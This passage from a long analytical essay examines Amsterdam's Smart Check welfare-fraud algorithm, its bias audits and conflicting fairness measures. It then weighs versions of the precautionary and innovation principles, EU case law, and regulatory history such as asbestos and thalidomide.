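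One reason for the disagreement may be that the pilot had no proper comparison group. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the system, but according to Lighthouse the system had completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening. The two descriptions may be compatible, because according to Çapkurt, staff went through a six-question checklist for the applications that Smart Check flagged. That would mean they reviewed the system's output rather than independently screening every application. If so, the city could compare the system only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when different people had applied, so neither verdict is well supported.

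### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a correction that still worked in the pilot would probably have left Smart Check biased by some other measure. Lighthouse's figures for the first model, before reweighting, show how much the bias found depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
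| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Three correct measurements of the model's bias gave different results. The model was 29% harder on non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, and its false positive rate was 70% higher for them. But the flags it gave Dutch applicants were wrong 19% more often, so it was biased against the Dutch by that measure.

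The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which deals with scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. For any group, the measures obey an identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate, the share of the group whose applications deserve investigation. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of applications deserving investigation that the system flags.

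The identity is only a way of counting the same people twice. Lighthouse's figures imply that of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants in the data, about 597 deserved investigation and 403 did not. The model flagged 354 of the 597, a true positive rate of 59%. A third of its flags were wrong, which is one wrong flag for every two right ones, so it also flagged 177 people who needed no investigation. Dividing 177 by 403 gives the false positive rate of 44%. In the symbols of the identity:

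- Non-Dutch applicants: 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592 ≈ 0.44
- Dutch applicants: 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444 ≈ 0.26

The base rates are about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, so the factor p/(1−p) is 1.48 and 0.89 respectively. Engineers cannot change that factor by adjusting the model. If they made the other two factors equal, so that in both groups 36% of flags were wrong and the system flagged 52% of the applications that deserved investigation, the false positive rates would be 43% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, almost the same as before.

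They could also equalise the false positive rates at 30% while keeping the share of wrong flags at 36% in both groups. The system would then have to catch 60% of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation but only 36% of the non-Dutch ones. Dutch applicants with errors in their paperwork could reasonably complain that they were more likely to be caught. When base rates differ, a system that makes mistakes can match two of these measures across groups but not all three, unless it flags nobody or is never wrong when it flags someone.

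Lighthouse goes too far when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The identity rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. The face-analysis companies in the Gender Shades audits cut their errors for darker-skinned women without raising them for lighter-skinned men. The conflict becomes unavoidable when engineers can no longer make the predictions more accurate and can only change how the errors are distributed.

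The measure that Amsterdam chose has a similar problem. Suppose the city had succeeded and wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. Only 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, so the 150 wrong flags per 1,000 would fall on fewer non-Dutch people. An applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 37% chance of being flagged if non-Dutch and a 28% chance if Dutch. Equalizing the false positive share spreads needless investigations evenly over groups, which is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't give individuals who have done nothing wrong an equal chance of avoiding one.

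The mathematics does not determine which measure to use. Weerts interviewed 14 people who work with data in and around the Dutch public sector. Some of their organisations first describe the possible harm in plain language, then look for a measure that fits it. Even then, applicants and officials may describe the harm differently.

The base rates of 60% and 47% describe applications in the model's data, as judged by city staff. They cannot describe Amsterdammers in general, because caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Weerts points out that reliable error rates ideally require a random sample, in which every case has the same chance of being checked. Without one, the difference between the two rates could partly reflect whom staff chose to investigate and how strictly they judged them.

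### What more work could have fixed

Some of Smart Check's faults could be fixed in ordinary ways. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, probably because more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", a far higher share than among real applicants. Suppose a model learns from data in which half of the cases are positive, and the city then uses it on applicants of whom 7% are positive. If nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 means about a 9% chance that the application deserves investigation, rather than 56%. The city would have to raise the threshold to about 0.94 for it to correspond to a 56% chance.

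Raising it would have taken little work and cut the number of investigations, but might not have corrected the new bias against women and Dutch nationals, which Lighthouse could not readily explain.

The city could also have collected better training data by investigating a random sample of applications. But at a base rate of 7%, it would have needed about 24,000 investigations, 15 times the number of applications in the pilot, to find as many positive cases as the original data contained. Nearly all of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong. A random sample of perhaps a thousand would have been enough to set the threshold and check for large biases, and collecting one seems the best use the team could have made of its extra 12 months.

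The labels were a harder problem. The city admitted that staff had to judge for themselves whether an application was worth investigating. Clearer instructions would have made their decisions more consistent. But one caseworker might think that a forgotten savings account of €300 deserves an investigation, while another thinks it deserves a phone call. More data will not show which of them is right, because they disagree about how the city should treat people who make small mistakes. A model trained on their decisions learns some mixture of the two policies, and an audit that uses the same labels counts any departure from that mixture as an error.

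Further work does not resolve the conflict between fairness measures either, as long as the groups' base rates differ and the system makes a substantial number of mistakes. Although the city could have published and defended its choice of measure, it could not have promised that the system was fair by every reasonable definition.

### Whether repair crowds out the question of use

People whom Smart Check would affect had objected to it well before the pilot. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard the city's plans in autumn 2021 and advised the city to stop in March 2022. It thought that using age was discriminatory and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of democratic control.

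The development team responded by removing age and some other variables, and continued. This addressed the objection about age, but no change to the variables could address the objection that the whole project was disproportionate. City council members first heard of the project in the month officials had planned to start the pilot, and they did not get to vote on whether to start it.

Several writers see this as a general pattern. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski calls risk regulation "techno-correctionist". She argues that regulators who take this approach tend to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom consider whether it would be better not to use it at all. The approach also works best on harms that are easy to count, and it can make policy decisions look like technical ones. The choice of the false positive share is a fair example,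 since it determined who would face needless investigations.

*Beyond Debiasing* (2021), which Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses wrote for the digital rights network EDRi, makes a related criticism of European policy. It argues that when lawmakers treat discrimination as a matter of biased data and models, they reduce a social problem to a design problem and leave it largely to technology companies. Weerts, who researches these methods, agrees that measurements and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination. She would also ask what happens to the people a system selects and whether they have an effective way to object.

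In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a more specific case about systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then base decisions about them on the predictions. They find that the same seven criticisms apply to all eight of the prominent examples they examine. At least three also apply to Smart Check: the label does not match what officials care about, the training data differ from the people the system will judge, and changes to the algorithm cannot fully remove differences between groups. Because redesign does not easily avoid these flaws, they want developers to bear the burden of proof before anyone deploys such a system.

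The argument is strongest where people could have seen the problem without a pilot. Rotterdam stopped using its own welfare fraud algorithm in 2023, after Lighthouse exposed racial and gender biases that particularly affected migrant mothers in poor areas. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified these biases before using the system by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Such problems are easier to see in hindsight, but Amsterdam's Participation Council did pick out age as a problem from a list of variables before any results were available.

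Amsterdam is also partly a counterexample. Its team had agreed in advance that the project would end if they could not correct the bias, and the tests they ran during the repair gave the alderman grounds to stop it. A city that skipped the audits would have had less reason to stop. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately often.

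In Amsterdam, trying to repair the system delayed the decision on whether to use it by about 20 months, counting from the council's advice. It also narrowed that decision to whether the system discriminated, and the alderman stopped the pilot because he could not rule that out. If the results had looked fair, the city would probably have used the system without ever deciding whether a 3% fraud rate justified scoring every applicant. The repair also took money, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could have hired more people to talk to residents instead.

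### Going back to caseworkers

Abandoning Smart Check returned the screening of applications to caseworkers but did not make it fair. By the city's own measurements, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the system, called the choice "a bit like no decision", because the old process has its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

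The city stopped because it could not exclude bias with certainty. Çapkurt rightly objects that nobody ever can, and that the real questions are how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise it. Caseworkers would fail the city's test as well. In a 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the same alderman wrote that the city cannot prevent bias in its handling of applications, since every human being has some.

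The pilot's results, though, undercut the comparison with caseworkers as a reason to keep Smart Check. The system ended up biased against women and Dutch nationals, as caseworkers were, and it sent more people to investigators. Continuing would have offered those groups no clear benefit. If the pilot had matched the earlier tests, with nearly equal shares and 20% better accuracy, stopping would have been much harder to defend, because it would have led to more needless investigations.

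The comparison also depends on the same doubtful labels, since staff decided which of the caseworkers' flags were wrong. And a difference in average bias doesn't show how the errors arise. A prejudiced caseworker affects only the applications they handle, and a colleague may judge differently, while a faulty model repeats its error for everyone. However, engineers can test a model on a thousand old applications and change it within days, which isn't possible with a caseworker.

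The city could also improve the human process without using Smart Check. According to the alderman's letter, a second employee checks every decision on an application, and the city planned to add random checks to the checks prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. Random checks could provide the unselected cases that Weerts recommends, and would help the city evaluate caseworkers as well as any future model.

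Such checks are needed because complaints reveal little. The city received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, and its records since 2020 use the word "discrimination" for only four complaints. An applicant under investigation cannot know whether the caseworker would have let through an identical application from someone else. Amsterdam also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council, who has campaigned for welfare recipients for decades, said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

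De Zwart would change the purpose of the technology. He asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Weerts uses a similar example, in which an employee reviews each file the system selects before the agency contacts anyone. A false positive there takes up some of the employee's time, and a false negative means that a person continues to miss out on money. Investigators would not visit anyone's home because of a mistake, but an agency would still have to check whether the system overlooked some groups more than others.

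## What a precautionary principle says

In March 2022, about a year before the pilot, Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop work on Smart Check. A precautionary principle is a general rule for deciding when such advice is right, but it has no agreed wording. The OECD cites a count of at least 19 definitions, so two supporters of the principle may disagree about most actual cases.

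Much of the disagreement is about four components: how serious the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, what measure follows, and who must prove what. How much evidence it is reasonable to require depends on how serious the harm is. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a paper on the history of cold fusion, gives the familiar rule that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it must be before anyone can ignore it. It quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which treat many people who turn out to be healthy to avoid sending a heart attack victim home.

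### Four versions

Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 contained an early version of the principle. Authorities could act on a risk that was not too remote, without having to show that damage would occur. West Germany developed a similar principle in the 1970s, and in 1987 ministers meeting in London adopted one for the North Sea. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. A stricter one came from a 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. In 2002 the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder described a version that forbids an activity until science shows it to be harmless.

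| Version | Seriousness of harm | Evidence | Measure | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea, 1987 | Possible damage from the most dangerous substances | Less than absolutely clear evidence of a causal link | Controls on what enters the sea, where necessary | Not stated |
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, within each state's capabilities | Not stated |
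| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects may be unproven | Precautionary measures, with no mention of cost | On whoever proposes the activity |
| Blackwelder, 2002 | Significant damage to health or the environment | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | A ban on the activity | On whoever proposes the activity, who must show that the damage will not occur |

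The Rio version is weaker than it may sound, because it rules out only one excuse for inaction, that scientists are not yet certain. A minister who does nothing because the available measures are too expensive has complied with it. The Wingspread statement imposes a duty to act despite uncertainty, but does not make clear whether cost could ever outweigh that duty. Blackwelder's version sets a higher standard of proof than criminal courts require, and nobody can meet it, since no experiment can show that something will never happen.

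A version of the principle can be strict about one component and lenient about another, so "weak" and "strong" are convenient but rough labels. Blackwelder's version applies only to significant damage, while Wingspread's applies to any harm. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, 2014) puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity and requires near-certainty that it is safe. But this version covers only harm that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction, so it would not apply to most products.

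### A weak and a strong verdict on Smart Check

All four versions in the table deal with the environment, and two of them mention health. Applying them to a welfare system means counting discrimination and needless investigations among the harms they cover. Politicians have already extended the principle in similar ways. The European Parliament resolved in 2017 that research on AI and robotics should follow the precautionary principle, and Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a Hawaii bill that would require innovators to show that their AI does no harm.

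Suppose that Amsterdam had applied a weak version of the principle, modelled on the Rio Declaration, just before the pilot. The harm would be discrimination in deciding whom to investigate, which officials could reasonably call serious after the child benefits scandal. The evidence would be the gap they had measured in the first model. They would not need proof that the corrected model also discriminated. The measure would have to be cost-effective, so they might let the pilot go ahead but, as a safeguard, have caseworkers screen every application independently and compare the results. The weak version does not specify who has the burden of proof, although only the city had the data.

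Under a strong version, modelled on Blackwelder's but covering any harm, a single needless investigation would count as harm. The Participation Council's suspicions would be enough evidence, the measure would be a ban, and the city would have to show that Smart Check would harm nobody. This would rule out the pilot and any later one, because every screening system wrongly flags someone. The city could test the system without consequences for applicants, as it did with the first model, but that would only show how many people it was likely to flag wrongly.

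Changing the standard of proof would reverse that verdict, even with the burden still on the city. If the city had to show only that Smart Check was no worse than caseworkers, its favourable internal tests would have been a good start. The standard of proof can therefore matter more than who bears the burden, although reversing the burden sounds like the most demanding part of a strong principle.

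### How EU law limits the principle

The EU wrote the principle into its treaties at Maastricht in 1992. It is now in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bases environmental policy on the principle without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) also applies it to human, animal and plant health, and gives non-binding guidelines for its use.

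The guidelines divide the work between scientists and politicians. Scientists first assess the possible harm as fully as they can with the available data and explain where they are unsure. Officials should consider a minority scientific view if the people who hold it are credible. Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may choose to do nothing, fund research or warn the public. If they restrict a product, the restriction must meet several conditions.

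Proportionality means fitting the measure to the level of protection society has chosen. Officials should not aim for zero risk, and should consider milder measures such as provisional limits or tighter controls, although a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. Consistency means that the measure should resemble those already taken in similar areas where the science is complete. For example, a city that accepts some needless investigations by caseworkers would need a reason to require that software never cause one.

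Officials must also compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of not acting, in both the short and the long term. This comparison includes more than money, and public health outweighs economic considerations. Finally, they must review the measure as evidence comes in. The restriction has no fixed end date and lasts as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high. The Commission therefore wants measures to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence, because a provisional ban could easily become permanent if nobody studied the problem.

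Producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to show that their products are safe before selling them. For products that need no prior approval, the Commission allows authorities to shift the burden of proof to the producer only in particular cases.

Critics whom the OECD cites complain that these guidelines do not set a minimum amount of evidence or deal with cases in which avoiding one risk creates another. The guidelines also assume that officials can easily lift a restriction, though a product's reputation may never recover from the suspicion.

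The courts have supplied part of the missing minimum. In 1997 and 1998 Monsanto and other companies notified the Commission that they would sell products such as flour from genetically modified maize. They used a simplified procedure for foods "substantially equivalent" to existing ones, which skips the full risk assessment. In 2000 an Italian institute found traces of protein from the inserted genes in the flour but saw no danger to health. Italian scientific bodies disagreed with one another, and that August the government suspended trade in the products. The companies challenged the suspension, and an Italian court referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

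In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), the European Court of Justice ruled that a state cannot restrict a food on a "purely hypothetical approach to risk", meaning suppositions that nobody has scientifically verified. The state needs evidence of a specific risk from that food, not just general worries about genetic modification. But it does not have to wait for a full risk assessment if the data are too poor for one. Italy therefore bore the burden of proof, but a light one, because the simplified procedure had involved only a limited safety check and the suspension was temporary. According to the court's press release on the case, *The mere presence of residues of transgenic protein in novel foods* (2003), the judges left it to the Italian court to decide whether the foods were equivalent.

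The case note *Precautionary Principle* recounts that a lower EU court had already rejected "purely hypothetical" risks in a ruling on antibiotics in animal feed. The EU's General Court was still citing the Monsanto judgment in January 2024. Bodson (2025) reports that two European courts have now brought precaution into a new area, their proportionality test for restrictions on free movement.

The test from this case law transfers fairly well to a biased welfare system, although it does not determine what a city should do about one. The claim that algorithms discriminate would be too general to justify a restriction, but a measured gap of 30% in the first version of a particular model would be specific evidence, even if nobody yet knew whether the correction had worked.

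The principle's legal force is less certain outside the EU. In 2000 the European Commission called it a general principle of international law, but that is still disputed. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it is a general principle and that states therefore have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. A government that doesn't accept the principle as international law would have less reason to accept this duty.

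### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Amsterdam's alderman stopped Smart Check because he could not rule out bias, but he could not have ruled it out for the caseworkers either. If that uncertainty is enough to forbid a way of screening applications, it forbids both Smart Check and screening by caseworkers, and the city has no permitted way to decide whom to investigate.

The American law professor Cass Sunstein made this objection to strong precautionary principles in general, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Approving a new heart drug, for example, might kill people through an undiscovered side effect, so the principle forbids approval. Refusing it might kill people whom the drug would have saved, and nobody can prove otherwise, so the principle also forbids refusal. Partial approval carries some of both risks. Sunstein concludes that the principle is paralysing because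 it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

People nevertheless feel that the principle tells them what to do. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice only some of the risks. They remember vivid accidents, mind losses more than missed gains, and tend to trust whatever seems natural. Someone who thinks of a new drug's side effects will find that precaution clearly favours refusing to approve it, while a patient waiting for the drug may find that precaution favours approval.

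The contradiction disappears if the principle applies only to new activities and refusing permission does not count as an activity. The Wingspread statement can be read this way, since it refers to an activity and its proponent. But this reading exempts caseworkers from scrutiny merely because they were there first, and that exemption needs a justification.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses a possible reason for caution about new options. People often understand the consequences of a familiar option fairly well, while those of a new option depend partly on possibilities nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the new option look better than it is. Suppose a city is choosing between caseworkers and new software. It gives a weight of 0.1 to outcomes missing from its list, and assumes that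 caseworkers would do at least 50 points better than the software in those outcomes. This adds at least 5 points in the caseworkers' favor, so the city should choose them even if the software has a weighted advantage of 3 points on the listed outcomes. The result depends heavily on the assumed 50 points. Some surprises are pleasant, and using caseworkers can also have unforeseen consequences.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies to Sunstein by limiting the principle to cases where it makes sense to guard against the worst outcome. *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, the rule would be absurd, because it would stop people from ever crossing a road. Gardiner takes from John Rawls three conditions under which the rule is reasonable: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities,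 they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes that they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which rules out invented disasters.

Smart Check does not meet these conditions. The city could estimate error rates from test results, and fewer needless investigations would have been a real gain to the people concerned. The worst outcome was also limited, because the pilot lasted only a few months and an employee checked each flag. So Gardiner's principle would not have required the city to cancel Smart Check. The conditions fit a technology that might cause a catastrophe and whose benefits people could do without or get in another way.

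A rough judgement can be enough to call a threat realistic, even when its probability is unknown. An engineer may know of a mechanism by which a new design could fail without knowing whether it fails once in a thousand uses or once in a million. A more serious limitation than not knowing the probability is that the three conditions rarely hold together, because people who want a technology usually care a great deal about its benefits.

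Daniel Steel, another philosopher, keeps a wider principle but tests the precaution as well as the danger. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) requires precautions to be proportional, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it. (The Commission uses "consistency" to mean treating similar products alike.) Efficiency means choosing the least damaging of the consistent precautions.

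In Amsterdam, "stop anything that might be biased" fails the consistency test, because it would also stop the caseworkers who would take back the applications. The city could raise the threshold to "stop anything that would probably cause more needless investigations than we have now". After the pilot, that rule would have applied to Smart Check but not to caseworkers. Efficiency would then favour a less burdensome restriction, such as further tests without consequences for applicants, over giving up the project, if it protected people equally well.

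Steel's method answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and people who already dislike a technology may choose one that the technology fails. In some cases, the alternative also fails every threshold that the technology fails. The principle then can't be used to choose between them, and officials have to compare the two risks directly.

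Rio's weak principle survives Sunstein's objection because it does not require anyone to avoid all risk. Sunstein regards it as a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand unambiguous proof of harm before they accept regulation. Gardiner's and Steel's versions also survive, as does the EU's if officials examine the costs of restriction. A reversed burden of proof can survive too. For example, regulators require evidence that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, but this requirement applies to a defined class of products, and some medicines meet it. Blackwelder's version does not survive if people apply it to every option, and neither does Wingspread's if it was meant to impose a duty that no cost can outweigh.

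Taleb's narrow version avoids paralysis in most cases because an activity and its absence rarely both threaten ruin. People who agree on a narrow principle can still disagree about what it covers. Taleb's paper calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops and treats nuclear power as a more contained danger. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank and a leading opponent of the precautionary principle, accepts it for nuclear power but rejects it for genetically modified crops.

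### The innovation principle

In Europe, industry responded to the precautionary principle by proposing an "innovation principle". In October 2013 the European Risk Forum published an open letter from 12 chief executives to the heads of the EU institutions. The executives, whose companies invested more than €21 billion a year in innovation, asked officials to assess and address the effect of any policy or regulation under consideration on innovation "as a driver for jobs and growth". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Innovation principle trap* (2018) describes the forum as a lobby platform for chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says documents it obtained show these industries trying to use the principle to undermine EU laws.

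The innovation principle's origin is a good reason to watch how people use it, but it is still reasonable to ask regulators to consider innovation. A regulator who never asks what a restriction would prevent people from inventing has overlooked some of its drawbacks. Reins and Ala-Lahti (2025), in *Innovation, precaution, and sustainable development in EU environmental law*, make the better objection that the principle adds nothing. The Commission's guidelines on precaution already require officials to examine the drawbacks of acting, and the EU's commitment to sustainable development covers economic progress. The innovation principle has no basis in the treaties and the courts have not recognised it, so it remains policy guidance. The Commission nevertheless includes it in the toolbox its staff use when they draft and evaluate laws.

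In its weak sense, "assess and address" means that officials weigh the effect on innovation along with everything else. In a strong sense, it means that they must prevent that effect, or permit new technology by default.

ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) takes a strong position against the precautionary principle. ITIF reasons that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage AI, rely on markets, liability law and existing regulation where those suffice, and add targeted rules for specific problems. It classes precautionary policies as bans, requirements for prior approval, or strict rules on use. It predicts that they would make AI slower to develop, more expensive and lower in quality, which would hold back adoption and economic growth and weaken countries that compete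 with China.

Restrictions certainly can have such effects. ITIF's recommendation to hold AI and people to the same standard of performance is also useful for cases like Amsterdam's. But its general argument depends on comparing "speculative concerns" with "concrete benefits", and in 2019 many of the benefits were forecasts too. Assuming that an innovation is safe because most are is sensible when nobody has studied it, but much less so for a welfare model in which auditors have already measured a bias. ITIF also defines precaution as a demand for proof of safety and then criticises milder rules as precautionary, although a law can require audits without requiring anyone to prove that a system is harmless.

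Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, calls the strong version of the action-oriented approach permissionless innovation. Under it, a restriction requires compelling evidence of a serious possible harm, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants the restriction. Otherwise people may experiment freely, and society deals with problems if they develop. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer compares the choice to a traffic light, with precaution as red and permissionless innovation as green, but accepts that many hybrids lie between them. An opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says that permissionless innovation should "largely" govern AI, which also leaves room for exceptions.

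Permissionless innovation works best where people notice harm quickly and can undo it, so a badly designed recipe app needs no licence. It works badly when the people affected can rarely detect the harm, as in Amsterdam, because a system may run for years before anyone gathers compelling evidence against it.

Only the weak versions of the precautionary principle and the innovation principle are compatible. Under weak precaution, officials must count uncertain harms, and under the weak innovation principle, they must count lost benefits. An official can do both by weighing the harm that permitting a system might allow against the benefit that restricting it would lose, and a single mathematical model can represent both principles. The strong versions each give one kind of loss absolute priority over the other. If safety has priority, even a tiny chance of serious harm outweighs any benefit,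 and if innovation has priority, no merely possible harm can justify a delay. An official therefore cannot follow both strong versions when a promising system might also be dangerous.

People can still disagree under the weak versions, because they estimate the losses differently. A welfare recipient may think one needless home visit is worse than a month's delay to better software, while the official who pays for the caseworkers may disagree. But each can say what would change their mind, such as a lower rate of wrong flags or a smaller saving, and the city can try to measure both.

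## What environmental and health regulation has shown

Regulators of chemicals, medicines and food have made decisions under uncertainty for more than a century, and in many cases people now know whether the danger was real. Their record gives some evidence about both missed harms and needless restrictions. The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Every case in the first volume is a missed harm, so it can show how such errors happen but not how common they are.

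### A century of asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces what followed. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the claim, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in North America were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

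The first health study of these workers, in 1930, examined 363 of them. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years and in none of those who had worked with it for less than four. Britain introduced the first controls on asbestos dust in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report. The controls covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought two prosecutions under them by 1968.

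Evidence of cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study of workers at a factory in Rochdale, though the factory's directors had tried to suppress it. Workers with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. It usually kills within a year, and a few months' exposure seemed enough to cause it. Britain and the EU adopted complete bans only in 1998 and 1999. A projection from that time put deaths in the EU at 250,000 to 400,000 over about 35 years.

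A study for Greenpeace Netherlands examined the last part of the delay, from 1965, when most experts had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, to the Dutch ban in 1993. It estimated that a ban in 1965 would have reduced the number of victims by 34,000, from an expected 52,600, and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

The diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, which helps to explain the delay. By the time workers fell ill, their factories had usually become less dusty, so owners could say that the danger had passed. Nobody could test that claim for another few decades. Gee, who visited British plants in the 1980s as a trade union's safety adviser, recalls workers pointing to the healthy pensioners at the annual party as proof that asbestos was safe. Former workers who had died or were too ill to come were missing from this evidence, as wrongly refused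 customers are from the bank's accounts.

The historian Peter Bartrip objects in *Too little too late* that hindsight has distorted accounts of the early years. That is a reasonable defence of officials in 1906, who had a handful of cases and one patient's story. It is much weaker for the years after 1930, because by then a government study had found disease in two thirds of long-serving workers.

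### Thalidomide and an official who waited

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. Companies marketed it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). An early warning about its effects on nerves came in December 1960, when Leslie Florence, a doctor, wrote to the British Medical Journal about patients who had taken the drug for eight months or more. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that these patients had abnormal sensations in their feet and then their hands, which subsided when they stopped taking the drug.

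In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, especially missing or shortened limbs. The drug came off the British market that November and most other markets by 1962. Regulators and companies acted far faster than they did on asbestos, but *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* estimates that about 10,000 affected children had already been born.

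The United States largely escaped the harm from thalidomide because a company needed approval before it could sell a drug there. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), withheld approval despite pressure to grant it. She was concerned about the nerve damage and possible effects in pregnancy. She did not have to show that the drug caused birth defects, because the burden of proof was on the company. The drug stayed on sale in other countries, where much the same evidence was available.

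The success of stopping thalidomide does not show that withholding approval is generally right, since an official who refused every drug would also have stopped it. More of the usual testing might not have revealed the danger, because the usual test animals were mice, which are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or monkeys. A permanent worldwide ban would have been a mistake, because doctors now use thalidomide to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and complications of leprosy, with checks that patients are not pregnant. Whether these checks work depends on how people use the drug. In Brazil, leprosy patients have shared their pills with others, and more children have been born with the same injuries.

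### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution say that regulators who fear another asbestos will restrict many harmless things. For the first volume of *Late lessons*, the editors asked industry representatives for examples and received none that they considered suitable. In the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles.

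To count as a needless restriction, a case had to meet two conditions. A government had to have taken regulatory action against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The chapter's list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science is still unsettled | 32 |
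| People raised an alarm but no government regulated | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Needless restriction | 4 |

The first group includes acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and global warming, so some of the critics' examples were very poor. The scare over a supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism is in the third group, because health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine. Vaccination in Britain still fell, but because of the scare rather than any action by regulators.

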